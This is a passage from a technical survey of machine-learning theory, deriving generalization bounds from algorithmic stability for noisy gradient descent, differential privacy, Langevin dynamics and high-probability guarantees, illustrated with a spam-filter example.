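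The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation s in every coordinate, it equals the squared distance between the centres divided by 2s². One step therefore contributes at most

(2Lη/n)²/(2η²σ²) = 2L²/(n²σ²).

The step size cancels because it multiplies both the gradient and the noise. The dimension does not appear because the two Gaussians differ only along the line between their centres. Combining this with three standard facts gives a bound on γ.

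1. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two whole sequences of iterates is the sum of the expected divergences of the single steps, each given the steps before it. Every term compares two runs at the same point, so the sum is at most 2L²T/(n²σ²).
2. Applying the same operation to both outcomes cannot increase the divergence. This covers projection, averaging the iterates, and keeping only the last one.
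3. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of half the divergence, which here is L√T/(nσ).

The expectation of a quantity with range B changes by at most B times the total variation distance, so

γ ≤ BL√T/(nσ).

The proof doesn't need convexity or smoothness because it never compares gradient steps taken from two different points. The test loss can also be a different function from the training loss. For example, a spam filter can train on the logistic loss, and the same argument with B = 1 bounds the change in its probability of misclassifying a given email. The coupling bound cannot do this, since a small change in the parameters can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

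Random batches complicate the first step, because a batch of m examples usually omits the replaced example but gives it a weight of 1/m when it is included. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) uses a lemma that bounds the contribution of one step by 8L²/(n²σ²), four times the full-batch value, if the batch holds less than a fifth of the data and σ is at least 8L/m. With less noise, the occasional large difference is easier to detect, and the contribution can be much larger.

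### Stability from differential privacy

A privacy guarantee implies stability whatever the algorithm. Let p and p′ be the probabilities of some event on S and S′. Differential privacy gives p ≤ e^ε p′ + δ. For the complement of the event, with the datasets exchanged, it gives 1 − p′ ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ. Adding the two inequalities shows that

p − p′ ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) ≤ ε/2 + δ,

so γ ≤ B(ε/2 + δ). Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2020), in *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, quote the looser value 2ε for δ = 0.

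A stable algorithm need not be private. The sample mean has γ of about 4/n, but it is deterministic and so not private at all. Watson and colleagues show that if the loss is λ-strongly convex and the algorithm returns the exact empirical risk minimiser, replacing an example moves the parameters by at most √(2γ/λ). Adding noise on that scale to the output then makes the algorithm private.

For noisy descent, the direct calculation is sharper than the route through ε. Inserting the privacy noise σ² = 8TL² log(1/δ)/(n²ε²) into the bound on γ gives

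γ ≤ Bε/√(8 log(1/δ)).

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, this is 0.082B, whereas the general inequality gives 0.46B. The privacy guarantee must also cover very unlikely outcomes, which barely affect an expected loss.

Neither value shrinks as n grows. More data lets the algorithm use less noise for the same ε, and the two effects cancel exactly. So privacy noise at a fixed ε does not give the 1/√n rate, which is why the guarantee for noisy SGD in the previous section needed the coupling argument. If ε instead fell as 1/√n, the noise would add a term of order LR√(d log(1/δ)/n) to the optimisation error, and this term grows with the dimension d.

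### How much noise it takes

For smooth convex losses, the coupling bound for the averaged iterate is about L²ηT/n. The new bound is smaller when

σ > B/(Lη√T).

With B = 2LR, this means that ησ√T exceeds 2R, so the noise accumulated along any one direction would carry the parameters further than the diameter of the domain. For the standard step size η = R/(L√T), the threshold is σ = 2L. The private spam filter with 1,000 features has σ = 0.038, about 1/52 of that threshold. Coupling gives it a bound of 0.0032, while the noise gives 0.165 with full batches.

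Raising σ to the threshold would ruin the training. The noise term in the optimisation error, ησ²d/2, would be at least 2R²d/(ηT), which is small compared with LR only if ηT is much larger than 2Rd/L. For the spam filter, ηT would have to be well above 2,000, but it is only 32. The noise bound is therefore useful mainly for very long runs and for losses on which coupling does badly.

Non-smooth convex losses are such a case. For full-batch descent, coupling gives γ ≤ 2L²η√T + 4L²ηT/n, and the noise bound is smaller than the first term once σ exceeds R/(ηn). With the standard step size, this threshold is L√T/n, which is 0.0032 in the spam example. The privacy noise is twelve times that, so with the hinge loss and full batches, the bound on γ drops from a useless 2 to 0.165.

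Extra noise can also lower the bound on excess population loss. Let L = R = 1, T = d = n and η = 1/√n. The optimisation error is then at most 1/√n + σ²√n/2, and γ is at most 2/(σ√n). The best choice is σ = (2/n)^(1/3), which gives a total of

2.4n^(−1/6) + n^(−1/2).

For n = 10,000, this is 0.52 with σ = 0.058, whereas the noiseless bound at these settings was vacuous.

But taking smaller steps gives a better guarantee than adding noise. With T = n steps of size η = ½n^(−3/4), noiseless descent has an excess population loss of at most about 2n^(−1/4), or 0.20 for n = 10,000. Noisy descent with a retuned step size has a bound of the same order, with a slightly larger constant.

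Noise can reduce the number of full-batch steps. If σ and η can both be chosen freely, the noisy bound reaches order d^(1/4)/√n after about n/√d steps, while the coupling bound takes about n²/d steps to get there. For d = n = 10,000, that is 100 steps against 10,000, ignoring constants. But each full-batch step computes n gradients, so one pass of ordinary SGD still takes less computation.

### Projection makes the bound level off

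The divergence bound 2L²T/(n²σ²) grows without limit in T because it covers the release of every iterate, although the algorithm may release only the last. Earlier privacy bounds grew in the same way, and it was unclear whether longer runs really leak more information. Altschuler and Talwar showed that, for convex, smooth losses on a bounded domain, the divergence stops growing after about 2Rn/(Lη) steps, which is roughly how long the replaced example would need to push two runs to opposite ends of the domain.

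The full-batch case shows why, with explicit constants. Consider only the last K steps. Whatever happened before, both runs start these steps inside W, so they are at most 2R apart. Now push one run towards the other at every step. A push of 2R/K per step closes the initial distance, and a further 2ηL/n undoes the separation that the replaced example causes. Gradient steps on a smooth convex loss with η ≤ 2/β never widen the remaining distance, and neither does projection, so after K steps the two runs coincide. The noise hides the pushes at a price. A push of length p costs p²/(2η²σ²) in divergence, and the total is

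K(2R/K + 2ηL/n)²/(2η²σ²).

A small K requires large pushes, and a large K pays for the replaced example many times. The minimum is at K = Rn/(ηL), where the total equals 8LR/(ησ²n). This no longer depends on T. It replaces the growing bound once T exceeds 4Rn/(ηL), and for the last iterate it gives

γ ≤ (2B/σ)√(LR/(ηn)).

In the spam example, the levelling starts after 1.3 million steps, so it doesn't help a run of 1,000 steps. If the step size shrinks as R/(L√T), the levelling requires more than 16n² steps.

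The effect matters for runs that continue with a fixed step size. In the coin example from the section on smooth losses, with n = 10,000, L = R = 1 and η = 0.01, γ for the projected run eventually reaches 1 without noise. With noise of σ = 14, the level used for sampling, γ never exceeds 0.028. Even this figure is pessimistic, since noise of that size spreads the parameter almost evenly over the interval, and turning over one coin changes the parameter's expected value by only about 0.0001.

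Altschuler and Talwar also prove that their privacy bound is tight up to a constant factor, by comparing a symmetric random walk in an interval with one that drifts slightly to the right. The theorem requires the noise accumulated up to the levelling point to be small compared with the interval. With the constants in their proof, this makes the levelled divergence in the formula above at least 3,000. Pinsker's inequality gives a useful bound only for divergences below 2, so the tightness result does not carry over to stability.

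Because the bound on γ levels off, a guarantee on population loss no longer requires stopping early, but the guarantee is weaker. If the algorithm returns one of its iterates, chosen at random, the bound on γ holds at every T and the usual bound on the optimisation error still applies. In the limit of long runs and small steps, with the best choice of ησ², the two bounds add up to about 3.8LR(d/n)^(1/3). For 10,000 emails, this is 0.18 with a single feature and 0.81 with 100 features, whereas stopping after 1,250 steps guaranteed 0.037 while also providing privacy.

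The divergence levels off much sooner when the losses are strongly convex. Altschuler and Talwar find that it stops growing after about 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors, even without a bounded domain.

Factors other than noise can also keep the expected gap small in long runs. *Convex SGD* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2024) bounds the gap of ordinary SGD by order 1/√T + 1/√n, up to logarithms, for smooth convex losses on a bounded domain. Like the result for the projected coins, this bound applies to the gap and not to uniform stability.

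### Langevin dynamics over short runs

Most work on stability from noise concerns stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the sampling method from the first section with an adjustable noise level. The noise on each parameter has standard deviation √(2η/τ), where τ is the inverse temperature. A large τ means little noise. On the gradient scale this is σ = √(2/(τη)), and for full batches the bound from the start of this section becomes

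γ ≤ BL√(τηT/2)/n.

The noise bound grows with the square root of the training time ηT, whereas the coupling bound for convex losses grows in proportion to ηT. With B = 2LR, the noise bound is smaller than the coupling bound once the training time exceeds 2R²τ.

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved a bound of this order in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, using the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. They assume that the loss is bounded and that the gradients of any two examples differ by a bounded amount. Their bound doesn't depend on d.

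Non-convex losses need noise for stability. For example, a training loss may have two valleys with a ridge between them. If noiseless descent passes close to the ridge, replacing one training example can send it into the other valley, so the two runs end far apart. Isotropic noise makes the choice of valley random, with nearly the same probabilities for both datasets.

With one random example per step, the distributions can move apart only at a step that draws the replaced example, which happens with probability 1/n. At such a step, the squared Hellinger distance grows by at most τL²η/8, where L now bounds the difference between two examples' gradients. Averaging over the draws gives a squared distance of at most τL²ηT/(8n). This argument therefore bounds γ only to order BL√(τηT/n). Mou and colleagues recover the factor 1/n by also counting how much the noise brings the distributions together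 in the other steps. This requires η ≤ (ln 2)/(τL²). Each larger step at the start of training adds a term of order B/n.

How useful such a bound is depends largely on the temperature τ. At τ = 1, the average training loss hardly affects the parameters. A Bayesian posterior multiplies the likelihoods of all n examples, which corresponds to τ = n. The full-batch bound is then BL√(ηT/(2n)).

### Langevin bounds that hold for every T

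With small steps, long runs approach the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−τF_S(w)). This limit is very stable. Replacing one example changes the exponent by an amount that varies by at most 2τB/n over the domain. The Gibbs distribution is therefore (2τB/n, 0)-differentially private, and the inequality above gives

γ ≤ τB²/n

for any loss with range B. In the coin example with τ = 1, this is 0.0004.

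For convex losses, the expected training loss under the Gibbs distribution is at most d/τ above the minimum. Choosing τ = √(dn)/B balances the two terms and bounds the expected excess population loss by 2B√(d/n). However, guarantees for the Gibbs distribution apply to a run only in the limit. A non-convex run may take exponentially long to cross from one valley to another, so a proof that relies on convergence may require an equally long run.

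*On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (2019) proved time-independent bounds for the continuous-time process, with bounded Lipschitz losses and weight decay, the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) then proved such bounds for the algorithm itself in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*. When the batch lacks the replaced example, they couple the two runs by giving each the other's noise reflected in the plane halfway between them, instead of using the same noise for both. The distance between the runs then fluctuates and can reach zero, while weight decay pulls distant runs back towards the origin. Together, the reflected noise and weight decay shrink a suitably chosen concave function of the distance by a fixed factor per unit of training time. A batch that contains the replaced example, which occurs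 with probability m/n, adds at most 2Lη to the distance. The expected distance therefore levels off, as it did for strongly convex losses.

For Lipschitz, smooth losses with weight decay, the resulting bound on γ is of order

min(ηT, 1) · (m/n + √(ηd)).

The term √(ηd) is the error from replacing the continuous process with finite steps. When η is of order 1/(n²d), the bound is of order m/n for every T and does not otherwise depend on d. The bound also holds with projection.

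With 10,000 emails and 1,000 features, such steps would have to be about 10⁻¹¹ long, so a training time of 1 would take 100 billion steps. When λ < β, the rate's constants also contain the factor exp(2τL²(β − λ)/λ²), which is about 10⁷⁸ for L = β = τ = 1 and λ = 0.1. The factor disappears only when λ ≥ β, which makes the penalised loss convex. The proof also needs batches that omit the replaced example, so the bound still grows with T for full batches.

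Farghly and Rebeschini also drop the Lipschitz condition. They assume instead that the loss is smooth and dissipative, which means that

⟨∇ℓ(w, z), w⟩ ≥ a‖w‖² − b

for some positive a and b. Far from the origin, the gradient step then always points back inwards, and all local minima lie within √(b/a) of the origin. The bound becomes min(ηT, 1) · (m/(n√η) + √η), which for a fixed batch size is of order 1/√n if η is proportional to 1/n. A remark in the paper recommends η of order 1/√n, but that would give only n^(−1/4). The constants are in general exponential in d, and the bound diverges as η goes to zero.

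Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, removed the inverse step size under nearly the same assumptions. They follow the KL divergence between runs on two independent datasets and show that each step multiplies it by a factor below 1 and then adds an amount of order η. The divergence therefore levels off, and the expected gap is of order √(min(ηT, 1)/n). The factor depends on a logarithmic Sobolev constant, which measures how quickly the starting point stops affecting the Langevin process. Mou and colleagues had already objected that arguments using such constants lead to exponential dependence on dimension. Part of the added amount would remain even if both datasets gave the same gradients, but Futami and Fujisawa can remove that part for strongly convex losses and for bounded losses with weight decay.

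The bounds compare as follows, leaving out τ, L and other constants:

| Source | Assumptions | Order of the bound | Dependence on d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | bounded loss and gradient differences | √(ηT)/n | none |
| Farghly and Rebeschini | Lipschitz, smooth, weight decay | min(ηT, 1) · (m/n + √(ηd)) | through √(ηd) |
| Farghly and Rebeschini | smooth, dissipative | min(ηT, 1) · (m/(n√η) + √η) | generally exponential |
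| Futami and Fujisawa | smooth, dissipative | √(min(ηT, 1)/n) | through the constants |

*Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also considers dissipative losses. It adds noise for these losses because two runs with shared randomness don't approach each other the way they do for strongly convex losses. Some networks with one hidden layer and some robust regression problems satisfy the dissipativity condition.

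Dadi and Cevher (2025), in *Generalization of noisy SGD in unbounded non-convex settings*, do not assume dissipativity and require only an isoperimetric inequality, which restricts the tails of the loss. They use the smoothing effect of Gaussian noise to keep the divergence between two runs bounded for all T. The argument also yields privacy bounds that do not grow with T. Altschuler and Talwar (2022) had thought convexity essential for such bounds, because two runs near the boundary between valleys can move apart.

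A 2026 argument by Harel and colleagues avoids mixing times altogether. As Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, present it, the argument compares the output with the random starting point instead of with a run on another dataset. Let π be the distribution of the starting point, and let G have density proportional to e^(−τF_S(w)) relative to π. For any distribution Q,

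KL(Q, π) = KL(Q, G) − τE_Q[F_S] − log Z,

where Z is the constant that normalises G. If G is the stationary distribution of the training process, the divergence from G never increases during the run. It therefore stays at or below its starting value, which is KL(π, G) = τE_π[F_S] + log Z. Substituting this makes log Z cancel, and for non-negative losses

KL(Q, π) ≤ τE_π[F_S]

at every step. A PAC-Bayesian bound, a type that the section on uniform convergence covers, turns this into a gap of order √(τ/n). For τ = 100 and n = 10,000 that is about 0.1, whatever the dimension, the run length or the shape of the loss. The requirement on G is strict, though. The continuous process meets it, but Langevin descent with finite steps settles at a slightly different distribution.

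When τ exceeds n, this bound is vacuous, yet models that fit their training data closely often need such low temperatures. Maurer and colleagues replace τE_π[F_S] with a quantity computed from the data. Let A be the area under the curve of mean training loss, plotted against inverse temperature from 0 to τ. If a model drawn from G has zero training loss, and losses lie between 0 and 1, its population loss is at most

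2(A + log(2√n/θ))/n

with probability at least 1 − θ. On data with a pattern to learn, the training loss falls quickly as the temperature drops, so A can be far smaller than τ. It stays large on random labels, even if the model eventually fits them. Existing convergence guarantees for Langevin algorithms are too weak to make the computed values rigorous for neural networks, so Maurer and colleagues calibrate them with a heuristic based on the training data.

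## Guarantees that hold with high probability

For a deterministic, γ-uniformly stable algorithm whose loss has range B, the generalization gap is at most of order

γ log(1/θ) + B√(log(1/θ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − θ over the training set. A proof of this appeared in August 2026, twenty-four years after the first bound of its kind. In the same month Dewasurendra showed that no bound in terms of γ, B, n and θ alone can have a smaller order. The constants are large, though, and at ordinary sample sizes a much cruder argument gives better numbers.

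### Why the average is not enough

A bound in expectation limits the average gap over all the training sets that 𝒟 could produce, but a practitioner has only one. Large positive and negative gaps can cancel in that average. An algorithm that always returns the same spam filter has γ = 0 and an expected gap of zero, but its training loss on a given set of 10,000 emails may differ from the population loss by 0.01B because the sample is finite.

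The excess population loss is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/θ times its mean with probability at most θ. The private spam filter with 100 features had an expected excess of at most 0.037, so its excess is below 3.7 with probability at least 99%. This bound is useless because the loss varies by at most 2. A good guarantee should depend on θ through log(1/θ), which is 4.6 when θ = 0.01, compared with 100 for 1/θ.

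We assume the algorithm is deterministic until the discussion of randomised algorithms below, so γ bounds the change in loss itself, not just its average over the algorithm's random choices.

### Five bounds on the stability term

Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained the first bound in 2002 from McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality. Replacing one training example changes the population loss of the trained model by at most γ and its training loss by at most γ + B/n, so the gap changes by at most 2γ + B/n. McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far the gap can rise above its mean, which is at most γ. With probability at least 1 − θ,

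gap ≤ γ + (2γ + B/n)√(n log(1/θ)/2).

The part that depends on γ is of order γ√(n log(1/θ)). This is satisfactory when γ is of order B/n. But γ is of order 1/√n for one pass of SGD on a smooth loss and for the penalised minimiser with the best λ, so in both cases the bound does not shrink as n grows.

The factor √n comes from bounding the changes in population loss and training loss separately, although they mostly cancel. When one example is replaced, the loss changes by a function of the test point that is at most γ in size. The gap changes by the difference between that function's population average and its training average. If the function were independent of the other examples, this difference would be about γ/√n. Combining n independent changes of that size gives about γ rather than γ√n.

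*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) reduced the stability term to √(γB log(1/θ)), using techniques from differential privacy. It also proved that the mean squared gap is of order γ² + B²/n, which suggested that the right dependence on γ was linear. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2019) obtained γ log n log(n/θ). *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shortened the proof and improved the term to γ log n log(1/θ). *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the factor log n.

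With n = 10,000, γ = 0.01, B = 1 and θ = 0.01, and without constants, the stability terms are:

| Source | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√(n log(1/θ)) | 2.15 |
| Feldman and Vondrak (2018) | √(γB log(1/θ)) | 0.21 |
| Feldman and Vondrak (2019) | γ log n log(n/θ) | 1.27 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n log(1/θ) | 0.42 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ log(1/θ) | 0.046 |

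Each bound also has a sampling term B√(log(1/θ)/n), here 0.021, which is present even when γ = 0. At these settings, the logarithms make both 2019 bounds worse than the 2018 bound. The 2026 bound avoids this drawback because its term γ log(1/θ) is smaller than the 2018 bound's √(γB log(1/θ)) whenever γ log(1/θ) is below B. Otherwise, both terms are at least B and the bounds give no useful guarantee.

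### The reduction to weakly dependent terms

Bousquet and colleagues turned the problem into one about sums of random variables. As in the proof in expectation, let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′ᵢ. Define

gᵢ = E[F(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)],

where the expectation is over z′ᵢ alone. Replacing A(S) by A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) changes each of the two losses by at most γ, so the gap is within 2γ of the average of g₁, …, gₙ. These terms have two useful properties.

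1. The model A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) was trained without zᵢ, so gᵢ has mean zero over the draw of zᵢ, whatever the other examples are.
2. Replacing some other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

Together, the two properties make any two terms nearly uncorrelated. By the first property, E[gᵢgⱼ] does not change if we subtract from gⱼ its value with zᵢ redrawn, and then from gᵢ its value with zⱼ redrawn. This leaves the expected product of two differences, each at most 2γ, so E[gᵢgⱼ] is at most 4γ². The 2002 argument does not use this, and would give the same bound if all the terms were copies of one another.

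The variance of each gᵢ is at most B²/4. Adding up all the products bounds the root mean square of the gap by

2γ + √(4γ² + B²/(4n)),

which is 0.041 in the example. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, a paper from November, give the inequality in this form, with the actual variance of the loss in place of B²/4.

A bound that depends on log(1/θ) requires higher moments. The p-th moment norm of a random variable X is ‖X‖ₚ = (E|X|^p)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e‖X‖ₚ with probability at most e^(−p). If the p-th moment norm of the gap is of order pγ + B√(p/n), setting p = log(1/θ) gives the bound at the start of this section.

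Bousquet and colleagues bounded the moments by grouping the examples into blocks of two, four, eight and so on, up to a single block containing them all. They averaged gᵢ over the other examples in example i's block, one block size at a time. The step from blocks of size b to blocks of size 2b averages out b more examples and changes gᵢ by about γ√(pb). Within a block, b such changes are conditionally independent, so their sum is about √(pb) times as large, or pbγ. There are n/b blocks, so by the triangle inequality the total is at most about pnγ. This bound is the same at every block size, and the factor of log n comes from adding it up over about log₂ n block sizes, or 14 for 10,000 examples.

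### Counting fixed points

The August proof avoids the blocks by splitting gᵢ into a part that depends only on zᵢ and a remainder hᵢ. The first parts are independent of each other and give the sampling term. The remainder has mean zero over the draw of zᵢ and also over the draw of the other examples.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen begin with the case where every example is a fair coin εᵢ = ±1. The remainder must then have the form hᵢ = εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other coins and changes little when one of them is turned over. To control all the moments of the sum at once, they bound the expectation of exp(t Σ hᵢ) for a small t, which comes down to bounding

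E[∏ᵢ (1 + εᵢaᵢ)], with aᵢ = 2tqᵢ.

If the aᵢ were constants, this expectation would be 1. In general, it equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map. To define the map, we draw u₁, …, uₙ uniformly from [−1, 1] and send each sequence of coins x to the sequence whose i-th coin is +1 if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise. The probability that x is sent to itself is ∏ᵢ (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2, and summing this probability over all 2ⁿ sequences gives the expectation above.

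There are unlikely to be many fixed points. Suppose x is one, and y differs from it in s places. For y to also be fixed, each of the s corresponding numbers uᵢ must fall between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y), and this interval has length of order s/n because the aᵢ barely change. There are many choices of y, but the probabilities shrink fast enough that their sum is bounded for every n. With the constants in the proof, the expected number of fixed points is at most about 6.4.

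The proof extends the result from coin tosses to arbitrary data by drawing a second copy of each example and tossing a coin to decide which of the two to use. Once the pairs are fixed, only the coin tosses are random, so the earlier result applies after a small correction. The resulting bound on the p-th moment norm of the gap is 33pγ + B√(2p/n).

The November paper proves the moment bound by a different method that also covers vector-valued quantities such as gradients. It allows a separate constant γⱼ for each position j in the dataset and replaces γ with the root mean square of these constants. For the algorithm that trains only on the first email, γ is as large as B, but the root mean square is B/√n, so the new bound falls with n.

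### A stable learner with a large gap

The lower bound of Liu and Lu holds only with constant probability, so it does not settle whether γ must be multiplied by log(1/θ). Bousquet and colleagues found functions gᵢ for which this factor is necessary, but the functions' values grow in proportion to nγ, so they do not come from a learner with bounded loss.

Dewasurendra explains why the natural example fails. In this example, each training example contains a fair coin, K is the sum of the n coins, and the learner predicts the next coin with strength γK. On a linear loss the gap is γK²/n, which reaches order γp with probability about e^(−p). The prediction then has size γ√(np), which must stay below B, so p must be less than B²/(γ²n). But γp is larger than the sampling term B√(p/n) only when p is greater than B²/(γ²n), and for those values of p, clipping the prediction to the allowed range removes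 the effect.

The construction that works gives each example a huge number of coin-flip features that are unrelated to anything else. In a typical training set, no feature is +1 on as many as 5/8 of the examples. The number of features is chosen so that, with probability of order e^(−p/2), exactly one is. The learner searches for such a feature and lowers its loss on examples where that feature is +1. This reduction grows gradually, up to γp/16, as the feature's share of +1 values approaches 5/8.

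Replacing one example can change the strengths for all the features at once, each by at most γ. The loss depends only on the largest signed strengths, so it changes by at most a multiple of γ. When a lopsided feature appears, the training loss falls by an amount of order γp, but the population loss does not change, because the feature is equally likely to take either value on fresh examples.

Two more parts complete the learner. The memorising table described earlier covers the likelier events, and an extra coin in the loss supplies the sampling term. By including groups of features with different maximum strengths, Dewasurendra obtains a single learner for which

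P[gap ≥ c · min(B, γp + B√(p/n))] ≥ e^(−p)

for every p from 1 up to a constant fraction of n, where c is a universal constant. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give a second construction in November with c = 1/256, valid for all n and all p ≥ 1.

Many analyses of an optimiser first bound γ and then apply a general theorem that uses only γ and B. The lower bound means that the second step cannot improve on γ log(1/θ). A better guarantee has to use another property of the algorithm or the data, such as curvature or a limited number of features. For 10,000 examples, the first construction needs more than 10¹³⁰ features, so it is no evidence that gradient descent on a realistic problem has such a gap.

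### What the constants do to the bound

The explicit form of the August theorem is

|gap| ≤ e[33γ log(e²/θ) + B√(2 log(e²/θ)/n)]

with probability at least 1 − θ. For n = 10,000, γ = 0.01, B = 1 and θ = 0.01, this is 6.0, although the gap can never exceed 1. More data alone would not help. At this θ, the first term stays above 1 unless γ is below about 0.0017. If γ = 1/√n, the bound first drops below 1 at about 363,000 examples. The constants in the November paper lower this to about 311,000.

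The 2002 inequality gives a bound of 3.1 for the same settings. This also exceeds 1, but it is smaller than the bound from the later theorem that improved on the inequality's order. With γ = 0.01, the 2002 bound remains the smaller of the two until n is about 38,000.

The root-mean-square bound does much better. Chebyshev's inequality turns it into

|gap| ≤ 2γ + √((4γ² + B²/(4n))/θ),

which is 0.23. With γ = 1/√n it drops below 1 at about 510 examples. Its dependence on θ is poor in theory, since 1/√θ grows much faster than log(1/θ). But for γ = 1/√n the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one only when θ is below about two in a million. For the failure probabilities that people usually ask for, one should use Chebyshev.

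The worst gap at 99% confidence lies between 0.021 and 0.23. The lower bound comes from a learner that memorises its training examples and has loss γ on any example not in its list. For each example, a fair coin flip adds either 0 or B − γ to the learner's loss. This learner is γ-uniformly stable, and its gap is at least 0.021 with probability about 1%.

A held-out test set is more informative than any of these bounds. With 1,000 test emails and B = 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the population loss is at most 0.048 above the test loss with 99% probability, for any training algorithm.

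### Randomised algorithms

Noisy projected SGD is deterministic once its random seed has fixed the batches and noise vectors. If, for a given seed, replacing any one example in any dataset changes the loss by at most γ, all the bounds above apply to that seed. The seed is independent of the data, so if it fails this condition with probability θ₀, the whole run has the same guarantee with failure probability θ + θ₀. Bassily and colleagues state a theorem of this kind in their 2020 paper, based on the 2019 bound of Feldman and Vondrak. The theorem's condition treats each pair of datasets separately, whereas the argument above needs a seed that is good for all pairs at once.

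Coupling proofs are well suited to high-probability guarantees because the shared Gaussian noise cancels in every draw, not just on average. The coupling bound holds for every seed in noisy full-batch descent. It also holds for every seed when the algorithm passes through the data in a fixed order with constant or decreasing steps, including on non-smooth losses.

When stability comes from the noise itself, the two outputs may be far apart for a fixed noise sequence. This stability still gives a high-probability bound on the gap averaged over seeds, because the loss averaged over seeds is a deterministic function of the training set with the usual stability constant γ. However, large positive and negative gaps for different seeds can cancel in that average.

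With random batches, the number of times r that the algorithm draws the replaced example varies from seed to seed. On a smooth loss, r draws separate the outputs by at most 2ηLr/m, where m is the batch size. Any of the n examples may be the replaced one, so r must be bounded for all of them. If the algorithm makes 10,000 single random draws from 10,000 emails, each email is drawn once on average, and with probability 99.9% none is drawn more than nine times. The constant for a typical seed can therefore be nine times the average one.

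Longer runs draw examples more evenly. The private spam filter with 1,000 features draws each email about 16 times on average, and with 99% probability it draws none more than 37 times. For a seed where this holds, γ is at most 0.015, compared with 0.0032 in expectation. The second figure is lower partly because it relies on averaging the iterates, which is not guaranteed to help if most of an email's draws come early.

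For non-smooth losses, a looser bound on the number of times an example is drawn is enough, because the bound on the distance already contains a term of order η√T and √T extra draws do not change its order. Bassily and colleagues bound the probability that an example is drawn more than T/n + √T times by e^(−n/2). This is correct, up to a constant in the exponent, when T is at least n². For T = n = 10,000, the true probability is about e^(−370), which is far larger than the stated e^(−5000) but still negligible.

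The November paper requires less than stability for each seed. It assumes mean-square stability: for every pair of datasets that differ in one example and every test point, the change in loss has a root mean square over seeds of at most γ. With probability at least 1 − θ over the training set, the root mean square of the gap over seeds is then at most

84γ log(e²/θ) + 2√(V log(e²/θ)/n) + 4B log(e²/θ)/n,

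where V is the variance of the loss on a fresh example, averaged over seeds. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove this by treating the loss as a function of the seed, which is a vector in a Hilbert space, and applying their vector-valued theorem. In 2023 Yuan and Li had bounded the average absolute gap with an extra factor of log n. To cover a single seed as well, they had to modify the algorithm by bagging, which combines runs on subsets of the data.

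Chebyshev's inequality also turns the new theorem into a high-probability bound, though again not one that covers every seed. For the private spam filter, the mean-square constant is at most 0.0065 and the logistic loss has a range of 1 on the domain, so the root mean square of the gap between population and training loss, over both training sets and seeds, is at most 0.027. With probability at least 99% over the training set and the seed, the population loss is therefore less than 0.27 above the training loss.

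A guarantee on excess population loss needs one more term, because the smallest training loss F_S(w_S) can exceed F(w⋆) on a particular training set, even though it is at most F(w⋆) in expectation. With probability at least 1 − θ, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference by LR√(2 log(1/θ)/n), which is 0.030 for 10,000 emails with L = R = 1 and θ = 0.01. The bound on the optimisation error must also hold for the particular run, and it depends on the noise, which does not cancel here.

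### Faster rates under curvature

The sampling term makes these bounds at least of order 1/√n, however small γ is. For λ-strongly convex losses, the expected excess population loss of the empirical risk minimiser is only of order L²/(λn), and researchers had been asking since 2009 whether the same rate holds with high probability. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, proved that it does up to a logarithmic factor, with a bound of order L² log n log(1/θ)/(λn).

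The idea is to follow the difference ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w⋆, z) instead of the loss itself. By the Lipschitz condition, this difference is at most L‖w − w⋆‖. By strong convexity, F(w) − F(w⋆) is at least (λ/2)‖w − w⋆‖². Combining the two,

Var[ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w⋆, z)] ≤ (2L²/λ)(F(w) − F(w⋆)).

This type of inequality is called a Bernstein condition. It means the sampling error shrinks as the model improves. If x is the excess population loss, the sampling error is of order √(L²x log(1/θ)/(λn)). When this error is the main contribution to x, solving for x shows that x is of order L² log(1/θ)/(λn).

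The November paper removes log n here too. Its bound for approximate minimisers is

1310 L² log(e²/θ)/(λn) + L√(2 · optimisation error/λ).

For n = 10,000, L = λ = 1, θ = 0.01 and an exact minimiser, this bound is 0.87. The expected excess is at most 4L²/(λn), so Markov's inequality gives 0.04, and it remains the better bound until θ is below about 0.0003. Making the second term small also takes many steps, because the projected subgradient method has an optimisation error of order L²/(λT) on such losses. The square root of that error falls only as 1/√T, so T must be of order n² to reach the rate 1/n. The analysis of non-smooth losses without curvature required the same number of steps.

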